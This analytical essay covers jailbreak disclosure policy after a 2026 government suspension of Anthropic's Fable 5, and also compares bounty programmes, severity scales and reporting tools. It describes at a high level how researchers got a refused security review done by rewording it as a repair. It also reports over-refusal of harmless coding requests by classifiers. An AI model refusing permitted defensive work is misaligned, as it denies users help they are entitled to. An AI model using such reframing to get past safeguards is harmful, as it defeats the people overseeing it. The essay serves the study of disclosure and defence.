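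Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It promised to comply but argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It predicted that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release. This is plausible because British government testers had found even universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

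The shutdown also shows that an AI model is much easier to withdraw than ordinary software. Nobody could have removed Microsoft's web server from customers' machines when Code Red spread in 2001, but a single letter was enough to end everyone's access to Fable 5.

### Three accounts of the bypass

The government has said the least of the parties involved. It cited national security, but Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details and officials described the evidence only orally. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress" in their talks. None of this explains why officials thought the bypass dangerous enough for an emergency order, though they may have had reasons they did not share.

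Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, appears to have said nothing in public. Anthropic wrote only that the government "became aware" of the researchers' report, so it isn't clear whether Amazon gave it to officials or whether Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon was less of an outsider than the L0pht had been, since it was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Claude through its cloud business.

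On 12 June, Anthropic said the report involved a few minor, previously known flaws that Fable 5 had found when asked to read and repair some code. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company said that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

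If those tests are sound, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But they are Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a strong interest in that result. Outsiders can't repeat the tests without the report.

The closest thing to an independent account comes from Katie Moussouris, who wrote Microsoft's 2010 announcement of coordinated disclosure and now runs Luta Security. She told Techzine (*'Fix this code'*) that she was the only outside expert to have read the report. In her account, the researchers gave Fable 5 code with publicly known flaws and asked for a security review, which it refused. They then asked for much the same work, but presented it as an ordinary repair. The model did it and, after a few more steps, wrote scripts to test the result.

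Moussouris argues that this was not a jailbreak, because finding, fixing and testing flaws is routine work for defenders. Her description supports Anthropic's claim that the finding was minor, although she was campaigning against the order when she gave it. But it was a jailbreak by the usual definition, since the researchers got help that the safeguards had just refused. Her better argument is that Fable 5 should not have refused the first request.

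The two accounts may also describe the same code, written by Fable 5, in different words. A script that tests whether a repair works often has to attack the flaw, so a defender can call it a test when an official would call it an exploit. The same overlap existed on Bugtraq, where Elias Levy had defended publishing details of flaws partly because administrators needed them to check patches.

### How Anthropic got the model back

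The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that the few answers that got through were too vague to help an attacker. It also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported CAISI's view of the old safeguards accurately, the government's own testers had doubts about the case for the order, or at least saw no general weakness in those safeguards.

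CyberScoop gave the blocking rate as 99.9 percent. The difference between 99 and 99.9 percent matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 63 percent. At 0.1 percent, it is about 10 percent. Attempts on one account are rarely independent, though, and a company can ban the account after the first dozen. Both rates apply to the technique that Amazon reported and don't measure how well the classifier blocks variations that nobody has reported yet.

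The price was that Fable 5 now refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's classifiers already worked with what it calls a safety margin, which means that they block some requests that are probably harmless because these resemble harmful ones. A wider margin catches more attackers and annoys more customers. Suppose programmers send a million requests a day and 100 of them come from criminals. If a wider margin raises the share of criminal requests caught from 95 to 99 percent, it stops four more. If it also raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 1 to 2 percent, it blocks about 10,000 more of those. (These numbers are invented, but harmless requests surely outnumber criminal ones by a great deal.)

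Anthropic had made the margin unusually wide at launch, and believed that Amazon's researchers had got only a little way into it. When Fable 5 refuses a customer's request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. But Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8, among other models, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. On the company's own evidence, then, the new classifier did little for security, and it may have been mainly a condition of reopening.

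Anthropic announced several other changes on the same day:

- A new team would watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe kind, such as a jailbreak that criminals were using against power grids, the company would start on temporary defences as soon as it had confirmed the danger.
- Anyone who found a possible cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 could report it through HackerOne, a website that many companies use to receive and reward reports of flaws.
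- Government testers would get earlier access to the most capable models and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's staff and computing power to help them.
- Anthropic would tell officials about significant jailbreaks, give them its reports on misuse before publication, and let them test new safeguards.

Anthropic said that its list mixed earlier work with new proposals. It had worked with government testers for almost two years, and in the month before the launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, had already set out a general approach to the security of advanced AI.

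### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic also wanted a common way to rate how severe a jailbreak is, so that a government would know when to act. In early July it published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale and a list of what its classifiers should block. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

Anthropic classifies repairing known flaws as harmless and finding flaws that other models can also find as low risk, though Fable 5 still blocks many such requests as part of its safety margin. It classifies developing exploits as high risk and made no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. By Anthropic's own categories, the single demonstration in Amazon's report was therefore more serious than the "routine defensive" work the company had described.

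The scale works differently, because it starts from what an attacker gains. Whoever rates a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No gain | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the same technique helps with | One vulnerability only | Many different targets and tasks |
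| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents several times the danger of the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy and well known the technique is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Anthropic's examples, which range from a database attack found in common tutorials, at CJS-0, to a public prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack, at CJS-4.

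Adding the scores can hide a danger that is extreme in only one respect. A jailbreak that yields expert-level results but is narrow, laborious and secret scores 4 for capability gain and little or nothing for the rest. Anthropic therefore lets raters raise the final level, but never lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no defence is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

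Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a free component that many programs use to keep logs. The flaw became public in December 2021, and it let an attacker run commands on a vulnerable server by getting the server to log a certain piece of text. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, the capability score would have been high, because no other tool could have given the attacker the same help. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw in the same code today, the capability score would be zero and the rating would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

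A moving baseline makes sense for a decision like the one in June, because shutting down one model protects nobody from an attack that eight others will help with. Amazon's finding would have scored zero based on Anthropic's tests, so a government that accepted both the tests and the scale would have had no reason to act. The reasoning is sound regardless of who proposed it, though the result is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale within weeks of losing its most important product for 19 days.

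The weakness is that the baseline rises and falls for reasons outside a developer's control. If every company releases a poorly protected model that can write a certain kind of attack, a jailbreak that unlocks such attacks will score zero everywhere, even though the world has become more dangerous. A jailbreak's rating could also drop as rivals catch up, without the developer fixing it. How serious this weakness is depends largely on whether a rival's poorly protected model counts as an existing tool.

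That question matters in practice because protection varies so much between models. Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, described 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models in a press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Each attack combined techniques from more than 60 that are publicly documented. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or on Fable 5, after spending more than $14,200 by its own estimate. How much a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds for attackers depends on whether Fable 5 is much better at hacking than Grok, which they can jailbreak for about $58, and the jailbreak counts don't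 measure that.

Publishing a technique raises its score on the last axis, discoverability. The score is zero while a trusted finder keeps the technique secret and reaches the maximum once he posts it. This is close to Schneier's picture of the danger rising as word spreads. But Anthropic also wants to use the rating to decide how quickly to respond, so a finder who is tired of waiting could speed up the response by publishing. Krebs's figures for Microsoft between 2003 and 2005 suggest that vendors were responding faster to public flaws long before such a scale existed.

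### What became of the scale and the reporting programme

Security professionals recognised the idea at once. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies have long used to decide which software flaws to fix first. It says AI developers are reaching a conclusion that people who manage software flaws reached years earlier. In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), the Spanish security writer Chema Alonso welcomed the idea because many papers on jailbreaks report only how many forbidden prompts from a standard list got an answer, which reveals little about what an attacker could do with the answers.

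In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed a very similar scheme. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scheme also has four axes and a moving baseline, but scores each axis from zero to three. Capability gain and scope determine a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery determine its likelihood. Capability gain has more influence than in Anthropic's draft, because it limits how far the other scores can move the result in either direction. The Forum says that a company should handle a jailbreak that scores zero through its ordinary rules and security ratings, and warns that such a jailbreak isn't necessarily harmless.

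Anthropic may have helped write the Forum's version, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm this. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scheme before then. Five months after the shutdown, the industry had a second draft with wider backing, but not yet a standard that a government could apply to another report like Amazon's.

Anthropic opened the HackerOne programme to anyone, which was a real change from its closed programme for jailbreaks about weapons. But the company does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, how it rated them or how quickly it acted. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the programme finds serious jailbreaks or mainly small gaps in the safety margin. Anthropic could show that the rating scale works by publishing the ratings of jailbreaks it has already fixed.

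### What a government can force

Amazon's report was not full disclosure. Officials had it before the public knew it existed, and the details that became public came mainly from Anthropic and Moussouris, who both wanted to show how harmless the bypass was. The pressure on Anthropic came from a legal order. No wave of attacks preceded the order, and no customers had threatened to leave over the bypass.

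After Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator publicly posted what he described as a way around its safeguards on cyber and chemical subjects, along with what he said were the model's hidden instructions. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, which relies partly on another outlet's reporting, reports that Anthropic disputed that the posts showed a real jailbreak. Anthropic is not known to have changed anything in response. The comparison is rough because the two findings differed and Pliny's may have been weaker than he claimed, but it suggests that in June the channel used to report a finding mattered more than how many people could read it.

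The order changed what Anthropic did about this bypass. The company considered the behaviour low risk, so without the order it might have blocked it later or left it available to defenders. The speed of the repair is weaker evidence of the order's effect. Anthropic deployed a new classifier 18 days after the order, but OpenAI took at most five days to act on Dropbox's private report in 2024, when no government had threatened it.

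The order also helped prompt the scale, since Anthropic wrote that these events had shown the need for one. It probably also helped prompt the HackerOne programme and the team on constant watch. The promises to government testers are harder to attribute to the order, because much of that work had begun earlier.

Whether this was good policy depends on how dangerous the bypass was. In the model of Arora, Telang and Xu, a vendor that bears only part of the losses from a flaw does too little about it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order had the opposite effect, because the company lost its newest models for more than two weeks over a bypass that did the public almost no harm. A developer that expects such treatment will do too much to prevent it, most easily by refusing more harmless requests, since that mostly hurts customers.

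The order also applied to a model that was probably among the best protected. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 only after the new classifier was in place, so its result can't show how the model would have done on 12 June. But Grok and Gemini failed the same test after no more than a few hundred dollars of spending. A more capable model may deserve stricter treatment, and Fable 5 shared its abilities with Mythos 5. But an order based on one report penalises the developer whose model happened to be examined, while a test like FAR.AI's would at least have applied the same standard to all four.

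### The letter, and a reason to keep quiet

More than a hundred security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the US government to reverse the order. Moussouris warned that it hurt defenders more than attackers, who could switch to Chinese models or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. She knew export law unusually well, having worked from 2013 to 2017 on changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports with both civilian and military uses. The changes added exemptions that let researchers share details of software flaws across borders.

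Some evidence supports her warning. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, more than a thousand a day. Partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks of that period. But the order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview, which would make the loss smaller than the daily figure suggests.

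A reaction like this could also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. A researcher who finds a small gap may hesitate if her report could lead to millions of people, herself included, losing access to a tool. A company whose staff find a gap in a supplier's model may consult its lawyers before reporting it. Anthropic has promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, so researchers can no longer report one to the company without the government learning of it. This doesn't prove that reports have fallen, and FAR.AI announced hundreds of universal jailbreaks a month later. However, an established organisation with lawyers and funders can take that risk more easily than somebody working alone.

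Jailbreaks like Amazon's give honest users another reason not to report them, which software flaws rarely do. The patient in the clinics example has no use for strangers' appointments, so she loses nothing when the vendor fixes the program. But a programmer who has found a phrase that makes Fable 5 check her code for security problems benefits as long as it works. If she reports it, Anthropic will block it, and Fable 5 will refuse her requests again.

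Anthropic reduced this problem in October by letting approved users do more. Under its expanded Cyber Verification Program, security teams and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for help analyzing malware and finding and confirming vulnerabilities. Approved testing firms can also simulate attacks. A third tier, for work on systems such as power grids and banking networks, has the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant.

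The tiers differ greatly in practice. Anthropic gave its newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten simulated hacking operations and five attempts at each. With the ordinary safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the first tier, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. In the second, they blocked none and the model completed 34. Individuals can't yet join the second tier, however good their record, so a lone researcher who tests systems for a living still has a reason to keep a working bypass to herself. Neil Gorsuch had to make a similar choice in 1989 when he decided which administrators to trust with the Zardoz list, and some of the people he turned away were presumably honest too.

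## How developers receive jailbreak reports

Someone reporting a jailbreak needs an address to send it to and some sign that a person will read it. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the company now called SpaceXAI. Its bounty programme doesn't cover the behaviour of its models but gives an e-mail address for such problems, so he wrote there. He attached screenshots of several answers, including step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon, with the dangerous details removed. xAI sent only an automated reply.

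Barton-Cooper and Gleave described this in August 2026 without revealing the method. RFPolicy would have let Barton-Cooper publish the method after five working days without a reply, but anyone could then have used it to get the same weapons advice. xAI may have acted on his message without answering, and one unanswered e-mail is weak evidence of how the company usually handles reports. Still, when FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, attacked four leading models in 2026, it found universal jailbreaks most cheaply in xAI's Grok.

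### What each developer accepts

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for software flaws. The table shows the main channels in 2026. An NDA (non-disclosure agreement) is a contract that binds the finder to secrecy.

| Developer | Channel | Who can use it | Jailbreaks it covers | When the finder may publish |
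|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | After agreeing on the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Paid programme for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants, under NDA | Jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI | Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants, under NDA | Universal jailbreaks on biology | No date; the NDA covers all findings |
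| OpenAI | Public safety and security programmes | Anyone | None, with rare exceptions | – |
| Google | Feedback button and legal form | Any user | Complaints about single answers | – |
| SpaceXAI | E-mail address | Anyone | Any "model issues" | – |
| Meta | None known | – | – | – |

A finder can easily pick the wrong programme at OpenAI. The rules of its security programme list jailbreaks as out of scope, between two warnings in capitals to stop and read, and refer finders to a feedback form. In March 2026, the company opened another public programme for safety problems that aren't ordinary security flaws, but excluded jailbreaks from that too (OpenAI, 2026). It may make an exception if a flaw leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix.

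OpenAI takes reports of universal jailbreaks on biology through a private programme. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a finder to get answers to five biosafety questions with a single prompt, without setting off the moderation system. Applications were open for only two months, but in July OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and extended it to GPT-5.6. There is still no obvious place to report a universal jailbreak for hacking, unless OpenAI makes an exception or is running a private campaign on the subject. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November the company began to pay extra for especially useful reports of software flaws, but none of the changes in the article concerns jailbreaks.

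Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that someone outside the bounty programmes who finds a jailbreak about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons has nowhere safe to report it. They overlook a form on Anthropic's help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. If two specialists missed the form, other people who find jailbreaks probably will too.

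They also tried Google's channels. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, or fill in a legal form explaining why the answer was unlawful in their country. Google doesn't acknowledge the thumbs-down, and it warns people who submit the legal form that it may take no action. Neither channel lets users describe the jailbreak method, which Google's engineers would need. Longpre and colleagues found, however, that Google sorts prompt attacks into four kinds, accepts three of them as security flaws in its security programme and sends complaints about content elsewhere.

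In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades cover much more than reporting channels, so they are a poor guide for someone with a jailbreak to report. Google's arrangements for jailbreaks are clearly worse than Anthropic's, though both companies got a C+.

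Companies that accept jailbreak reports also decide how serious each jailbreak is. Anthropic rates entries to its paid programme at its own discretion, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers were. The only severity scale it has published is a draft for cyber jailbreaks. FAR.AI tests models for several developers and has contacts at others, yet Gleave and his co-author report that developers dispute its severity ratings, set their own schedules for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. People without such contacts presumably fare no better.

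### Why jailbreaks get separate treatment

OpenAI's stated reason is that safety problems in a model are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google similarly holds that such repairs need long-term work. A security team can reproduce a bug, ship a patch and close the case, but a team that blocks a jailbreak may soon see a variation of it. It therefore makes sense to send jailbreaks to the people who train models and classifiers, though they could also acknowledge a report and tell the finder what they did about it.

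OpenAI doesn't apply its reason consistently, either. Its public safety programme accepts reports of prompt injection against customers' AI agents if the attack works at least half the time, even though nobody knows how to eliminate that weakness from models. Prompt injection does differ from jailbreaking in that the victim is OpenAI's own customer, and engineers can often limit what a hijacked agent can do, as several vendors did after Rehberger's reports in 2025.

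Developers would also have to read many trivial reports. OpenAI gives rude language and facts that are easy to find with a search engine as examples of what it doesn't want reported, and an open channel for jailbreaks would probably receive many reports of both. Anthropic's open cyber programme will be a useful test of this if the company publishes its numbers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers ignore reports to limit their legal liability. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could help prove negligence in court. They add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. This shows that OpenAI was worried about liability, but not that it or anyone else ignored a report for that reason. Ignoring reports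 isn't obviously safer for developers, because an automated reply proves that the report arrived.

### Silence after the fix

The most common reason for secrecy is the danger of spreading a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and don't think anyone should post a powerful jailbreak on social media, but they object that the secrecy never ends. Anthropic forbids participants in its paid programme to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without its consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and message.

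OpenAI and Anthropic treat people who report ordinary software flaws far better than people who report jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a security report within three business days and to agree on a publication date once it has a fix, but it explicitly excludes jailbreaks from that policy. Anthropic tells finders on HackerOne that it fully supports their right to publish vulnerabilities, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* concerns the security of its systems and data. Both developers already know how to run coordinated disclosure but have mostly chosen not to extend it to jailbreaks.

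They could fairly answer that fixing a jailbreak achieves less than fixing a software bug, because a prompt that no longer works on one model may still work on a competitor's, and a small variation may still work on the same one. That justifies some silence after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret but letting finders describe their work in general terms, either after the fix or after a set period. This seems a fair compromise, and Anthropic would give up little by accepting it.

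The NDAs may even allow a dangerous jailbreak to keep working on other developers' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether someone who has reported a jailbreak to one developer under an NDA may warn the others. Anthropic's cyber programme expressly allows such warnings.

An NDA also removes the finder's leverage. Every deadline since RFPolicy has worked because the finder could publish when it expired, which participants in the Bio Bounty can't do. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", and some capable people apparently refuse to. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 programme, readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News mostly criticised it, and one who was interested in the subject thought the NDA was "a lot to ask". Many jailbreakers publish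 on X instead, which leaves them free to discuss their findings but gives developers no time to respond.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues studied 12 reporting systems, four of which belonged to AI developers: one at Anthropic, one at Google and two at OpenAI. Most of the others belonged to security bodies such as CERT/CC or to databases that collect accounts of AI failures. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of the experts worked at AI developers, but none at xAI.

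Many of the researchers interviewed didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. The reporting forms ranged from 7 fields, at OpenAI's security programme, to 53, at MITRE. Nine of the 12 reporting systems allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations, and three let the finder stay anonymous. The nine include security programmes that don't accept jailbreak reports, so the count overstates how many systems allow public disclosure of jailbreaks. OpenAI's separate form for reporting harmful content had no provision for public disclosure or coordination.

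Finders wanted short forms, while developers wanted to know the model's version, where the finder was, and whether the finder had reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name. If a jailbreak affected several companies, the finder had to fill in several forms with much the same information, and there was little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors.

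People who receive reports also told the researchers that they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide what to work on first. This suggests that publication still raises a report's priority, as it seems to have done at Microsoft between 2003 and 2005. Only the forms at CERT/CC and Google included a question about publication.

FLARE-AI, the tool that came out of the study, is an open-source web form that can send one report to many recipients. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a finder can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces a report in a standard format that the recipients' software can sort. The finder can just download the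 report, or send it to recipients chosen from a list of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default.

The tool does not forward reports about child sexual abuse material. It directs finders to the proper authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime, and a well-meaning finder could break the law by attaching a screenshot. Few of the existing systems gave any guidance on this.

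Security researchers tested early versions of the tool by filing reports on real flaws they had already found, and pointed out confusing terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also can't make developers read the reports they receive. If Barton-Cooper had used it in 2025, his report would presumably have gone to the same mailbox at xAI, but he could have sent a copy to CERT/CC, which would then have known that xAI wasn't answering.

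### A safe harbour and a clearing house

Researchers looking for a jailbreak usually ask a model for things that the developer's rules forbid, so even their first prompt can break those rules. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who do this in good faith. Longpre and colleagues call such protection essential and cite a 2022 proposal for researchers who study online platforms. They admit that a reporting tool does not settle a researcher's legal position.

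The rules of OpenAI's security programme promise a safe harbour for research on "model issues" that follows its policy, even though OpenAI won't take the results through that programme. This is more protection than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest. They worry that safe harbours may not cover jailbreaks, since developers exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Anthropic's position is less clear. HackerOne has a separate entry for AI research when it lists the protections a company offers. Its record of a now-closed Anthropic disclosure programme shows a general safe harbour but leaves the AI entry blank.

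Under OpenAI's promise, the finder must keep a vulnerability secret until OpenAI authorises its release, which the company aims to do within 90 days. Disclosure to OpenAI must also be "unconditional", and anyone who uses threats to get a response loses the protection. OpenAI presumably wrote the rule on threats to deter extortion, but it might also cover a researcher who announces, as Project Zero does, that she will publish on day 90 whatever happens.

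A safe harbour also works best for people who identify themselves. Developers catch attackers partly by watching for accounts with many blocked requests, and a researcher's account looks the same. A company can more easily spare her from a ban if it knows who she is. This doesn't help a finder who wants to stay anonymous because he fears the company.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main proposal is a clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, that would stand between finders and developers. It would:

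- check who the finders are and take in their reports all year round;
- rate each jailbreak on a common scale, with help from outside specialists;
- tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo of limited length;
- reward and credit the finder afterwards, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

The last task may put the most pressure on developers. A table of repair times would let governments and large customers compare developers without anyone publishing a prompt. Project Zero's figures do something similar for software. But developers would pay for the rewards, so the clearing house would depend on the companies it rated. Longpre and colleagues also warn that any central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and a collection of working jailbreaks for weapons would be especially tempting.

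0DIN, a programme run by Mozilla, already acts as a commercial intermediary, collecting jailbreak reports and supplying them to vendors. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 published reports and 767 hidden ones, and offers paying customers hundreds of days of early access. This arrangement resembles the "information cartel" that Elias Levy complained of in 2001. Customers can use the time to protect products they have built on vulnerable models, and their fees presumably help to pay finders. But when a jailbreak stays hidden for hundreds of days, the public cannot see how quickly the developer acted.

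By late 2026 developers had adopted only parts of these proposals. OpenAI runs its biology programme all year, and Anthropic has an open channel for one subject. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an arrangement to share information about jailbreaks, though outsiders don't know how much they share. FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC. No independent body yet rates jailbreaks and sets dates for publishing them, the way CERT/CC has for software vulnerabilities since 2000.

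### Comparing a jailbreak with a software bug

Publication can put pressure on a developer only if the developer can respond usefully and the harm in the meantime isn't too great. Jailbreaks differ from software bugs in both respects.

A hosted model runs on its developer's own servers, so a fix leaves no unpatched copies like those that let Code Red, Slammer and Blaster spread. Publishing a jailbreak after it is fixed therefore exposes far fewer people than publishing a software flaw after its patch, which makes the case for doing so stronger. There is also less reason to publish before the fix, because a willing developer may need only a few days to make it.

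A software patch seldom takes anything away from honest users, whereas a stricter classifier refuses some of their requests for as long as it runs. Suppose a new block prevents harm worth H a day to the public and causes honest users a loss of B a day. Society gains if H is greater than B. The developer bears only a share λ of the harm, as in the patching model, and a share μ of the users' loss, through complaints and cancelled subscriptions. It will add the block if λH is greater than μB. If λ is 0.05 and μ is 0.5, it acts only when the harm is more than ten times the users' loss. Publicity that raises λ to 0.25 lowers that threshold to twice the loss, much closer to the point at which society gains. But bad press over a harmless jailbreak can push a developer into adding a block that does more harm than good. The users' loss is therefore a reason to publish serious jailbreaks but not minor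 ones.

Developers can also satisfy the press by blocking one wording and leaving the rest of the class of jailbreaks open, as they did with the strings in the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. Better training reduces the number of jailbreaks in a class that work, but doesn't stop them all. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques for the improvement, and for GPT-5.6 it had also drawn on universal jailbreaks found by its own automated attacks. It also runs classifiers on top of the model's own refusals. A developer that can generate jailbreaks automatically learns little from one more published prompt, which weakens the case for posting single prompts. But a finder who shows that an announced fix has failed still gives the developer and the public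 new information.

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, whereas most software flaws are mistakes in one vendor's code. A public post reaches all the developers at once, including those that don't answer e-mail, but a report made under an NDA with one developer may never reach the others. This is a good argument against permanent secrecy but a poor one for posting immediately, since the slowest developer's model stays vulnerable while everyone reads about the technique. Waiting for every developer to fix it can also take a long time. If each of five developers independently has a 90 percent chance of blocking a jailbreak within a month, the chance that all five have done so is only 59 percent. An embargo therefore needs a fixed end, as it did in software.

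If a model's weights are public, the developer cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Old software has the same problem, but its users have a reason to install a patch, whereas a criminal would rather keep the unprotected model. Publishing a jailbreak for such a model puts pressure on the developer only over its next release. It may also do less harm than publishing one for a hosted model, because someone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. On balance, this weakens the case for publishing the prompt and makes it more valuable to publish test results before a release, when the developer can still keep the weights private.

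The people at risk from a jailbreak are often not the developer's customers. A clinic that learns of a flaw in its booking program can switch the program off or complain to the vendor, but a commuter who might die in a chemical attack has no contract with OpenAI and can do nothing with the details of a prompt. Customers may even prefer weaker safeguards because they get fewer refusals. Without most of the customer pressure that supporters of full disclosure relied on, much of the case for publishing technical details disappears. Developers also have less reason to act, so outside pressure is more necessary than it was in software. A public statement that a developer has left a serious jailbreak open for three months could supply that pressure without revealing the prompt.

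The published text of a jailbreak may itself be dangerous. Using a software exploit often takes some skill, and its author can demonstrate the flaw with a harmless version, as eEye did when it offered one that could only write a file. Anyone can use a jailbreak by copying and pasting it, and the most convincing proof that it works is the forbidden answer. This is a strong reason not to publish if the answer is about weapons, but no reason if it is merely rude. Barton-Cooper rightly removed the dangerous details from his screenshots, but a redacted screenshot is easy to fake and easy for a developer to dismiss. A finder in his position needs someone both sides trust to check the full answers and publicly confirm that they are real.
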